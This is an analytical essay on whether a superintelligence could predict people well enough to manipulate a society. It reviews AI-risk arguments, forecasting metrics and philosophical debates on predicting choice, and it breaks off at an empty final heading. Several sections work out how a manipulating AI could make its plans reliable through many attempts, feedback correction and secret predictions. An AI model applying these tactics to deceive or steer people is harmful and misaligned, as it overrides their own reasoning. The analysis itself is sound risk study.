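# Whether a superintelligence could predict people well enough to manipulate a society reliably

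## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, though still subject to physical law. One way it might gain power over people, according to writers on AI risk, is manipulation, which means getting people to do what it wants by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. The strong form of this claim is that a superintelligence could predict what people will want, feel and decide well enough to manipulate a whole society reliably. "Reliably" here means that it would very probably achieve the social result it intended, even when people resisted and circumstances changed.

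Accounts of AI catastrophe differ in how much they depend on this claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Under the "dominance doctrine", the first builder of a superintelligence overpowers everyone else, and the paper's examples of how are mostly weapons, such as engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and drone swarms. Under the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of the system. Under the "replacement doctrine", the mildest of the three, AI takes over much human work without overturning the military or economic order, but its adherents still see mass manipulation as one of the main risks. People who don't expect extinction therefore share the worry about manipulation, and refuting the claim would not rule out a catastrophe caused by weapons.

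### Four links

The claim involves four steps, each of which depends on the one before. Sensors capture a person's bodily and mental states. A model uses the readings to predict what the person will choose. The predictions guide interventions, such as a message, an offer or a threat. The interventions then produce the intended social result. Eurasia Review's *When AI Predicts Your Future, It Can Help Make That Future Happen*, an opinion piece about institutions that act on forecasts, recommends auditing them in similar steps, by recording what the system observed, what it inferred, what the institution did about it and what happened afterwards.

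Each step from measuring people to manipulating a society can fail even if the others succeed. Suppose an AI is trying to get a city's bus drivers to vote against a strike. It could measure their pulse through wristbands but not know whether a raised pulse comes from anger, fear or climbing stairs. It could detect anger correctly but not know whether an angry driver will vote for the strike or stay at home. It could know that he will vote for the strike but not what would change his mind, just as a barometer can predict rain but moving its needle won't prevent it. Or it could change his mind and several hundred others, but then a journalist might find the messages and the remaining drivers might vote to strike out of anger.

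An AI can also try to steer people without predicting their behavior in detail. For example, a large enough payment might settle a vote without any wristbands to monitor the voters. Weak sensors or weak models are therefore evidence against the claim that an AI could manipulate a society through prediction, but they leave open whether it could steer people by cruder means.

The limiting case of the first two links is an intellect that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which later writers named Laplace's demon. It knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and it can carry out every calculation on those data, so it knows the future as well as the past. This requires laws that permit only one future, complete knowledge of the present and unlimited calculation. Nature's laws may or may not be of that kind, but a superintelligence would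 never meet the other two requirements, because it must work from finite measurements on finite hardware (and in chaotic systems small errors of measurement grow quickly). A manipulator is also part of the society whose future it is computing, whereas the demon only observes. Even if physical causes fix every human decision, it may be that no machine could work those decisions out beforehand.

### Versions of the claim

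The best-known version of this idea in the AI risk literature comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he described six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage courses of action it favours. It might also get human AI researchers to help with intelligence amplification. Bostrom meant these powers to be relative to those of other agents, so the same AI would have less of a superpower if its targets had capable AI advisers of their own. His argument also doesn't depend on manipulation alone. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Nick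 Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, gives the relevant premise as a superintelligence having the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on earth, including humans, under its control.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes closest to stating the whole chain. In a Davos speech, published by the World Economic Forum as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), he gave the formula B × C × D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans. He said a system that understands people better than they understand themselves can predict their feelings and decisions, manipulate them, and eventually decide for them. His version depends on sensors. Companies and governments have so far recorded where people go and what they watch, but Screenshot's *Humans could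 soon be 'hacked' by AI, expert warns* quotes him as saying the next phase is "surveillance going under our skin". He has been less definite about dates. He gave ten to thirty years for algorithms that could advise people on whom to marry and how to vote, while WAMC's *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship* (2018) reported that he put the larger change decades, possibly a century, away.

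Harari's test, knowing people better than they know themselves, is easier to pass than it sounds. If a woman correctly predicts 60% of her own choices and a machine predicts 65%, the machine passes but is still wrong 35% of the time. Harari accepts a similar standard in Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, where he says that algorithmic recommendations need only be better on average than human decisions, and that people who find them better will hand over more and more authority. A machine could plausibly gain influence this way, but it would depend on people going along with it, so this is little evidence of how well it would do against people who don't.

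Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to governments and armed forces, made a similar claim in an interview in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Palantir CEO's AI Warning* (2026), he said that AI can predict people's behaviour, "which may mean you are predicting their actual thoughts", including thoughts they have yet to have. He wanted tighter control of this at home but argued against restricting it in war because rivals would use it anyway. The News International's *Can AI predict people's thoughts?* carried the same remarks, and neither report gives any measurement to support them. Eurasia Review cautions against reading them as a demonstrated ability to read minds. Predicting what people will do also doesn't necessarily reveal what they will think, since anyone can predict that a commuter will board the 8:10 train tomorrow while knowing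 almost nothing about what she will be thinking as she waits for it.

### Steering without detailed prediction

Prediction here means stating in advance what a person or group will do, with a probability that someone can score afterwards. Steering means acting on people so that they do what the steerer wants, whether or not the steerer foresaw their behaviour in detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this distinction in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent cannot predict its moves, since that would take equal skill at chess, but can easily predict that it will win. They conclude that as an AI gets smarter, its individual actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach the outcome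 it is steering toward.

Their example concerns people predicting a machine, but it also suggests that the machine would not need to predict people closely either. A strong chess player does not have to guess which bad move a beginner will make, because the strong player's position is good against all of them. If societies are like that, an AI's inability to predict individuals well would not protect them. But a chess program has access to the whole board, plays under fixed rules and can easily play millions of practice games, whereas most of a society's state is hidden, its rules change as events unfold, and an AI could practise on a real one only in public.

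### The case from irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reject the analogy with games. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control, like electricity or the internet. Their argument against superhuman prediction and persuasion starts with the claim that intelligence has no clear meaning as a single scale running from mice through humans to machines. They hold that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people got their power from tools, of which AI is one more. They therefore see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who work with its help.

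In chess, a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards fast sequential calculation. Most real tasks do not, and for the few that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to far outperform people in few real-world tasks. They think many other tasks have high irreducible error, which is the part of a prediction's error that no better model or data available in advance could remove, and that human performance is already close to the limit this error sets.

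Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The self-interest condition is important. They discuss an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some tests asked participants only whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and others asked them to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Believing a claim requires no sacrifice, and people give to charity of their own accord, so neither result shows that an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. They add that AI will be much easier to control if concerns about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. They also admit that their predictions are hard to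 make precise, because they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration (a mismatch between stated confidence and actual success) in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that because humans have stopped improving, nobody could do better. Biologists' predictions of protein shapes barely improved for years, until AI systems did much better, only partly because they calculated faster. A plateau may reflect a limit on how predictable the phenomenon is or only a limit of the people studying it, and telling the two apart requires an independent estimate of the noise. Both predictions can at least be tested, and researchers have since measured how well AI systems forecast and persuade.

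Even if both predictions hold, they concern only skill in a single attempt. An AI exactly as persuasive as the best human canvasser could hold a million conversations in an evening. A deceived person also often does not know that an act is against her interest, so a technician who thinks he is installing a routine update does not need to be persuaded to harm himself. However, Narayanan and Kapoor point to a constraint on any would-be manipulator. New knowledge about societies often requires experiments on people and organisations, which are slow because they impose burdens on society.

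### Moments, persons and populations

Claims about predicting people conflate three scales: what someone will do in the next few seconds, such as which of two buttons they will press; how someone's life will go over months or years, such as whether they will lose their home; and what a population will do, such as whom it will elect. Success at one scale is poor evidence for success at another. For example, a brain scanner that detects a hand movement just before it happens does not help predict whether the person will fall behind on rent next year.

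Populations can be easier to predict than their members. If a million voters each decided by tossing a fair coin, nobody could predict any one vote, but each side's share would nearly always be within 0.1 percentage points of 50%, because random differences between voters cancel out. They cancel less completely when people influence one another or react to the same news. If *n* voters each choose a given side with probability *p*, and their choices have an average correlation ρ with one another, the variance of that side's share is *p*(1 − *p*)[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]. With *p* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the typical error is about 5 percentage points, enough to reverse many elections, and adding voters would barely reduce it.

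### How to score a prediction

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that come true. It means little without a baseline. If 95 of every 100 employees stay in their jobs each year, a rule that always predicts "stays" is 95% accurate but never identifies anyone who leaves.

For quantities such as income or school grades, researchers usually report R-squared. They divide the model's total squared error by the total squared error from predicting the average for everyone, then subtract the result from 1. Perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the average scores 0, and a model that does worse than the average on new cases scores below 0. R-squared can make weak models look a little better than they are, since a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

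F1 is a suitable measure for predictions of rare events. It combines precision, the share of alerts that were correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the alerts caught: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the company Epic, that seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals while giving doctors many false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model was using information from the future. With a recall of one third, its F1 could not have exceeded 0.5 even if every alert had been correct.

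Probability forecasts are usually evaluated with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. If the best information available in advance leaves an event at 90%, even the best possible forecaster will average 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. This is irreducible error, and more intelligence will not lower it. Studies of people's answers and choices have a corresponding limit called the noise ceiling, which is the best score any predictor can achieve given that people do not answer or act consistently.

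### The arithmetic of reliability

A plan that depends on many predictions can be likely to fail even when each prediction is likely to be right. Suppose a plan needs 20 independent decisions to go as forecast, each forecast is right 90% of the time, and a single wrong forecast makes the plan fail. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. For the whole plan to succeed 90% of the time, each forecast would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. If noise in people's behavior kept accuracy below that level, no predictor, however intelligent, could make the plan 90% reliable.

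Some plans need only one of many attempts to succeed. If a manipulator makes 10 independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.7^10, or just under 3%, so the plan works about 97% of the time. A mediocre manipulator with many attempts can therefore be far more reliable than a brilliant one whose plan has many steps that must all succeed.

Even a long plan can be likely to succeed if the manipulator corrects failures along the way. If each step has a 90% chance of working, and the manipulator notices each failure and gets one more independent try at the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the 20-step plan about 82%. Engineers call this feedback control, which keeps a system on course by measuring and correcting it often, without having to forecast it far ahead.

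All these figures assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently, but they don't when people resist. Suppose there is an even chance that the public has been forewarned, in which case all 10 attempts fail, and that each attempt otherwise has a 60% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 30%, but the plan now works only about half the time. Failures can also expose the manipulator. If the attempts are made one after another at 30% each, and every failure carries a one in five risk of exposure that ends the campaign, the plan's chance of success falls from 97% to about 68%.

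## Philosophical arguments about whether will and desire follow laws

How reliable a many-step plan can be depends on how often forecasts of individual decisions can be right. If choices follow from motives, character and circumstances as regularly as physical effects follow from their causes, a well-informed observer could in principle predict them correctly almost 100% of the time. If they don't, some forecasts would be wrong no matter how much the observer knew. Philosophers debated this question long before concerns about AI arose, but mostly to understand free will and moral responsibility, so their conclusions about freedom often have no bearing on forecasting.

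### The case that conduct is calculable

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that human action is as regular as anything in nature. In his view, people see only that similar events keep occurring together and learn to infer one from the other, and they never observe a force by which a cause compels its effect. He pointed out that everyone makes the same kind of inference about people. A condemned prisoner infers his death as confidently from his guards' loyalty as from the sharpness of the axe. While he still hopes to escape, he tries to break through the stone and iron of his cell rather than persuade the jailer, whose character he thinks is harder to change. Nobody who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon expects to find it there an hour later.

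Hume knew that people also do surprising things, but he attributed these to hidden causes. In his example, a kind man gives a rude answer because he has a toothache or has missed his dinner. Similarly, a peasant can say only that a stopped clock often goes wrong, but a clockmaker finds a grain of dust in the wheels. Hume thought that capricious people might, like the weather, follow steady principles that are hard to discover.

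Hume's examples show less than he wanted. Nearly all guards obey and nearly all unattended gold disappears, so a forecaster can get these cases right without knowing anything about the individuals. The hard cases are those in which similar people act differently. The toothache explains the rude answer only after the fact, but a forecaster would need to know about it beforehand. And if an observer may always assume a hidden motive once someone has acted, no behaviour could count against Hume's claim that the same motives always produce the same actions.

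Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that conduct is calculable but disagreed with him about freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that if we knew all of a man's motives, even the smallest, and every outside influence on him, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse. Kant still called this man free. He distinguished the person as he appears in time, whose acts follow from earlier events, from the same person as he is in himself, outside time and governed by a moral law that his own reason supplies. Kant thought freedom required more than an action having its causes inside the person's mind, which he compared to the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up.

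Kant's kind of freedom would not protect anyone from being predicted, because a free person's observable behaviour would look exactly like an unfree person's. His claim that a man's conduct could be calculated as certainly as an eclipse depends on knowing every motive and every influence on him. That is about as much as Laplace's demon would need to know about the man, and Kant did not suggest that anyone could find it out.

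### Predictable but not compelled

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), accepted that someone who knew a person thoroughly, and all the inducements acting on him, could predict his conduct as surely as any physical event. Mill did not find this degrading, since our close friends are often certain how we will act and we don't feel less free because of it. We may even be offended if they doubt, for example, that we would return a lost wallet.

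Mill thought that the word "necessity" misled people because it covers both causes that can be counteracted and causes that can't. A man with no food will die whatever anyone does, while a man who has swallowed poison will die unless somebody gives him an antidote. Mill held that human motives almost always work like the poison, in that each has its effect unless another motive counteracts it. One such motive is the person's own wish to be different, which is itself among the causes that shape his character.

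Even if prior causes fully determine how a bus driver votes on a strike, it doesn't follow that any one party can determine the vote. That party would have to control or outweigh the other causes. If an AI frightens the driver into opposing the strike, a colleague's reassurance may cancel the fear, though the AI may in turn be able to cancel the reassurance.

Mill also thought that a science of human nature would be inexact, like the study of tides. The pull of the sun and moon accounts for most of a tide and can be calculated for any coast, but the wind and the shape of the seabed change the actual height by amounts that nobody can fully predict. Human conduct similarly has some large causes that most people share and countless small ones that differ between individuals. Everything that has happened to a person helps form his character, so the data on an individual are never complete. Mill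 thought that the small causes matter much less for large groups, and that a prediction which is only probable for an individual is certain for the masses. This last claim is too strong for groups whose members influence one another.

Elsewhere, Mill was more cautious about predicting groups. He wrote that society follows laws, but that they would not let anyone predict its history for thousands of years as astronomers predict the sky. He attributed the difference to the data rather than the laws. He added that working out the joint result of many social causes soon exceeds "the compass of the human faculties". A superintelligence might overcome this limit on calculation. The lack of data would be much harder to overcome, because many of the relevant facts about people's pasts were never recorded and reasoning cannot recover them all.

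Hume, Kant and Mill all assumed that prior causes fix what a person does, at least as far as an observer could tell. Swinburne (2011), in *Dualism and the Determination of Action*, leaves open the possibility that some decisions have no such causes, and argues that neuroscientists will most probably never predict difficult moral decisions with much success. Even if he is right, a manipulator would mostly need to predict choices that people don't agonise over, such as which headline to click. But a few difficult moral decisions could ruin a plan, for example if an officer decides to disobey an order or an accountant decides to report a fraud.

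### The underground man

Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *Notes from Underground* (1864) contains a famous protest against the idea that desire can be calculated. Its narrator argues with imaginary opponents who expect science to discover the laws of human wanting and list every future action in tables, like logarithms. He replies that a man given every comfort would still do something harmful and stupid to prove that he is a man and not a piano key. If the scientists calculated this rebellion too, the man would go mad on purpose to be rid of reason.

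Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* was partly an answer to the radical writer Nikolai Chernyshevsky, who believed that people would behave well once they understood their true interests. The underground man has a good case against that theory, since people often do knowingly hurt themselves out of pride or anger. But behaviour can follow laws without being sensible. If it were true that proud people who feel controlled will harm themselves to get back at whoever controls them, that would be a law of behaviour, and a statistical model fitted to data on enough proud people could capture it without any assumption that people are rational.

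Hume answered the underground man's argument more than a century before Dostoevsky wrote it. In a footnote, Hume observed that when someone tells us we aren't free, we are tempted to do something arbitrary to prove him wrong, and that our motive is then the desire to show our liberty. An onlooker who knew us could often have predicted the action. Mill likewise called the wish to prove that one can resist a motive "a new antecedent", meaning one more cause. The underground man also makes a prediction himself when he says how people would respond to perfect comfort.

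Even if you know that someone will act from spite, his choice is hard to predict when he has many ways to defy you. Suppose you tell a contrary man that he will order the soup. If the only other dish is salad, he will order the salad, so he is as predictable as an obedient man and just as easy to steer. But if the menu has 20 dishes and he picks any of the other 19 at random, your best guess will be right only about 5% of the time. When people must vote yes or no, they have only one way to defy a prediction, so spite is much less of an obstacle to predicting them.

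The underground man is also reacting to an insult. He rebels because someone has told him that his behavior can be calculated, and he would have had nothing to rebel against if the forecaster had kept quiet. People who learn of a prediction and defy it are a separate problem for forecasters. His last resort, going mad, would keep him unpredictable but harm him, and it would still suit a manipulator who only wanted him out of the way.

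### Deciding what to do and predicting it

Another objection starts from the point of view of the person choosing. Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, held that people's knowledge of their own present and future voluntary actions is a special kind of certainty because it does not rest on evidence. A woman wondering whether she will resign normally becomes certain by weighing the reasons for and against it and making up her mind, rather than by checking how often she has resigned before.

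Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, explains the difference between predicting and deciding with a player who expects to lose a match. The player may have predicted the loss because the opponent is better, or may have decided to lose on purpose. The expectation is the same in both cases, but the prediction is based on evidence and the decision on whatever seems to make losing worthwhile. A prediction also can't replace a decision. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who control a volunteer's thoughts through a chip in her brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk. She may be certain that she will go, but that certainty won't make her get up. For her to walk intentionally, the neuroscientists must also make her decide to walk.

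Some later philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, went further and denied that a person who is still deliberating can assign probabilities to her own options. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) reports one of their arguments, which concerns bets. A common way to measure how likely someone thinks an event is would be to see what odds she would accept on it. Suppose a woman who slightly prefers coffee can pay £9 for a ticket that returns £10 if she drinks tea. She may well buy the ticket, drink tea and keep the £1 profit. Her willingness to bet shows that she wanted £1 more than she wanted coffee, but not how likely she was to choose tea before the offer.

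This thesis is still in dispute. Rabinowicz challenged it, and Levi defended it against him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Alan Hájek rejected it in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and tried to rebut the main arguments for it, including the one about betting. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, agreed that some of those arguments fail but objected that he had overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis.

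Everyday cases seem to support the critics. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes someone who would like to call her mother on Mother's Day but has good reason to expect that she will say something cruel. Arguably she should not call, and she has to use a prediction about herself to reach that conclusion. Hieronymi describes a woman whose therapist is sure that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts the therapist and so believes that she will adopt, but she has yet to weigh the reasons and decide. As the reasons become clearer to her, she does not need to forget the prediction, and she will probably trust the therapist more.

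None of this limits what an outside observer can predict. Hampshire and Hart described how a person comes to know her own future actions. She doesn't consult evidence about herself, but that evidence may still exist, and the therapist in Hieronymi's example has plenty of it. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes between uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge and uncertainty due to not having made up one's mind. The woman in Hieronymi's example may have both kinds, while her therapist has only the first, which more information can reduce.

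Only a much stronger claim would limit what observers can predict. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) formulates one: if people choose freely, observers can't always predict them, even with full information about them and their situation, and even if they don't decide by a random procedure. Hampshire and Hart's argument does not establish this.

Their argument implies that no one can read a person's decision from her mind before she has made it. An observer can only infer what she will probably decide from her character and situation, or from any brain signals that come shortly before the decision. Once she has decided, asking her is often the easiest way to find out what she chose.

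### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that human behavior cannot be calculated. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. They conclude that no machine will ever equal human intelligence. Societies consist of many such brains interacting, so they are at least as hard to model.

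In this argument, a complex system has many parts that change over time, new kinds of part appear, and how the parts affect one another depends on context. Many such systems are also non-ergodic, which roughly means that a record of their past, however long, is not a fair sample of their future. You can use a million throws of a die to estimate how often each number will come up in later throws, but a perfect record of how people answered the telephone in 1990 would be a poor guide to how they treat unknown callers now, since mobile phones and spam calls have changed their habits.

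If Landgrebe and Smith are right, a superintelligence in the sense used here cannot exist, so it could not manipulate a society. But their argument depends heavily on how good a model must be to count as adequate. No computer represents the atmosphere completely, yet forecasters predict tomorrow's rain well enough for people to plan around it. Mill's tides are similar. Landgrebe and Smith expect AI to achieve a great deal in narrower tasks, so their argument does not rule out useful partial predictions of people. Such predictions may be enough for a manipulator, which only has to predict the behaviour that matters to its plan.

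Even if nobody can write down a model of the brain, a machine might still be able to do what the brain does. In the first edition Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would not master human language. Language models have since learned to hold long, fluent conversations by fitting patterns in text, without anyone first producing a mathematical model of a speaker's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that fluency is not mastery. But these systems make it harder to argue that a machine must model a whole complex system before it can reproduce much of that system's behaviour.

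Their argument works better against long plans. A manipulator that had learned how people behave from last year's records would be acting on people who had since changed, partly in response to its own messages. It could switch to feedback control, but then it would no longer be relying on foresight. Whether its knowledge would go out of date in a week or in ten years is an empirical question that the complexity of societies doesn't settle.

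### Preferences made at the moment of choice

So far both sides have mostly assumed that people's desires exist before they choose, and that an observer has to find out what those desires are. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt this in an experiment published in 1971. They showed 173 students pairs of bets with almost the same average value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each.

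Someone who prefers one bet to another should also ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The reverse inconsistency, choosing the riskier bet but asking more for the safer one, was rare, and 144 students never showed it. The usual explanation is that people choosing between bets focus mostly on the chance of winning, while people setting a price start from the size of the prize and don't lower it enough to allow for the risk.

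The students in this experiment did not play the bets for money, and economists suspected they had been careless. David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the test in 1979 with real payments. Participants who had chosen the safer bet still put a higher price on the riskier one about 70% of the time.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and others concluded that people often have no ready-made preference between two options and work one out when asked, in a way that depends on the question. If so, even a perfect brain scanner could not have read a student's true ranking of the two bets an hour before the experiment, because the student would not have had one.

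The students were still predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic had designed the bets to produce reversals and correctly predicted their direction. For such choices, knowing how a question will be worded may help a forecaster more than knowing a lot about the person answering it. Whoever asks the question also gains power over that person. Suppose a man values the safer bet at $4 and the riskier one at $7, but prefers the safer one when he has to choose. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for $7, let him swap it for the safer one, and then buy that back for $4. The man would be $3 poorer and have neither bet, even though he had agreed to every step. The trader would need to know nothing else about him, but could repeat the trades only until he noticed.

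How far this extends beyond unfamiliar bets is less certain. Plott later proposed that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback, so the inconsistencies fade with experience. Many preferences are also settled long before anyone asks about them. For example, whether a lifelong vegetarian wants steak does not depend on the wording of a menu. In politics, clever wording would probably move more votes on an obscure sewer bond question than on abortion, where many voters made up their minds years ago.

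## Predictions that change what people do

Hearing a prediction can change which option people prefer, just as the wording of a question can. A bus driver who learns that an AI expects him to vote against a strike may vote for it out of spite, or he may decide that the vote is lost and stay at home. Researchers call a prediction performative when people or institutions act on it and thereby change the outcome it was meant to predict. This is a problem for a forecaster who only wants to be right, but a manipulator could use such predictions to influence what people do.

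### Telling someone what she will choose

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that a person is not obliged to believe any prediction of her choice until she has made the choice. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagined a scientist who can see everything in a woman's brain, writes down what he sees and hands her the paper. If the paper describes her breathing, reading it may excite her and make her breathe faster, but the scientist can allow for this by writing down a rate that will be right once she has read it. MacKay thought the scientist could not do the same for the part of her brain that takes in the description, because believing the description would change that part and make the description false.

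MacKay's *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* considers someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. If her brain is deterministic, an observer who knows its state and everything that could affect it can predict her choice, as long as he doesn't tell her the prediction. If he tells her, he gives her a new chance to make up her mind. If he tries to allow for the effect of telling her, he must also allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end. MacKay credited the basic point to the philosopher Karl Popper.

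MacKay was too quick to say that the allowances never end. If the woman would still take the porridge after hearing "porridge", the prediction is right even though she has heard it. His point about "unconditional assent" is harder to answer. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) defines this as the agreement people owe to a claim, whether they like it or not, once they accept the theory and data behind it. People owe it to the predicted date of an eclipse because the eclipse will happen whatever anyone thinks of the forecast. The porridge prediction comes true only if the woman reacts to it in a certain way, so she would not be mistaken to reject it and eat prunes.

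This matters to a manipulator only if it has to tell people its predictions, and usually it doesn't. It could predict what she will do if she reads that the porridge is burnt, and then send her that message. MacKay's argument doesn't rule out such predictions.

### Copying the predictor

A predictor that keeps its prediction secret might still fail against someone who can work it out. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called a person "contrapredictive" if she gains more from surprising the predictor than she could lose by taking her worst option instead of her best. Poker players and generals are often in this position. Scriven also assumed that she knows all the predictor's data and has enough time and computing power to work out what they imply about her choice.

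Scriven's proof starts by supposing that the data imply she will pick option A. She can work this out too, so she picks something else, and the prediction is false. But true data cannot imply a falsehood, so the data did not imply A, and the same reasoning applies to every other option. Scriven concluded that even a predictor with complete knowledge of such a person could not predict this choice, although an observer might be able to explain it exactly afterwards. Keeping predictions secret from her would not help, because the predictor could not derive one from the data.

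In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that this proof tacitly assumes the predictor and the woman can both finish their calculations, which they saw no reason to believe. To predict her, he has to work through her calculations, including her attempt to copy his. To copy his, she has to work through them, including his model of her. Suppose each needs one hour more than the other has. If he has P hours and she has A hours, he finishes only if P ≥ A + 1 and she finishes only if A ≥ P + 1, and these cannot both be true. If he has ten hours and she has five, he finishes, she doesn't, and his prediction comes true, but if he has five and she has ten, he can only guess. Lewis and Richardson accepted only that for any given predictor there could be someone able to defeat it, which is a much weaker claim than that someone could defeat every predictor.

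A superintelligence would have far more computing power than any human opponent, so Scriven's argument gives people almost no protection against one that keeps its predictions secret. They would do better to choose at random, which Scriven recommended to anyone unable to copy the predictor. He also recommended adding options. In his Cold War example, a defender has enough missiles to give one city a 75% chance of surviving an attack. The defence works 37.5% of the time if the attacker picks at random between two cities, and 15% of the time if he picks among five. A more intelligent defender could not improve these odds without better missiles or advance knowledge of the random draw.

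Predictions are also hard to keep secret, because a manipulator has to act on them to benefit from them. Scriven's example is an insurer who refuses to cover a driver after reading his record. The driver learns from the refusal that the insurer expects another crash, and he may take more care. Scriven therefore advised a predictor with a secret source of data to save it until a lot is at stake, since using it warns the target. A manipulator that needs only one decisive success could follow this advice, but one that has to keep steering a society for years would give people many chances to work out what it knows.

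If a predictor has to reveal its prediction to the system it is predicting, the system can make that prediction false, however fast the predictor is. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red and a green light that flashes green when someone feeds it the prediction "red", and red when someone feeds it "green". The box is simple and fully deterministic, and nobody would say it has free will. Yet even a predictor with unlimited time and computing power could not give it a correct prediction, because the prediction helps cause the flash. An observer who sees which prediction the box receives, and doesn't feed it their own, can predict the flash every time.

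### Going along with a prediction

Some people give up money to act as they think a predictor expects. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. The experimenters told participants that the contents were already fixed, but not what they were. Taking both boxes therefore paid $1 more than taking Box B alone, whatever Box B held. Someone who thinks the AI can foresee her choice may still take only Box B, reasoning that people who do so will find $3 in it.

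In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B when an AI had supposedly made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel filled the box. The gap was wider in the second study, where 42% to 45% did so with the AI and about 15% with a random device. The third study used invented situations, such as a job interview, and found the effect with human experts as well as AI. Participants made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's.

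The AI in these studies never predicted anything. Participants in the second study still guessed that it was right about 62% of the time, and their guesses were similar whether they took one box or both. A manipulator could therefore benefit from a reputation for foresight it doesn't have. However, the stakes were a few dollars, and the rules of the game made taking one box attractive. To push people towards a choice it wanted them to make, a manipulator would also need to control what they expect to gain from it.

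In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the results after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted "both boxes", so Box B was always empty, and fewer and fewer people took it alone. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although it never changed its predictions. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a simpler explanation for part of the rise is that people stopped choosing a box that kept turning out to be empty. More surprisingly, 30.6% still took only Box B in the fifth round.

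### Published forecasts that come true

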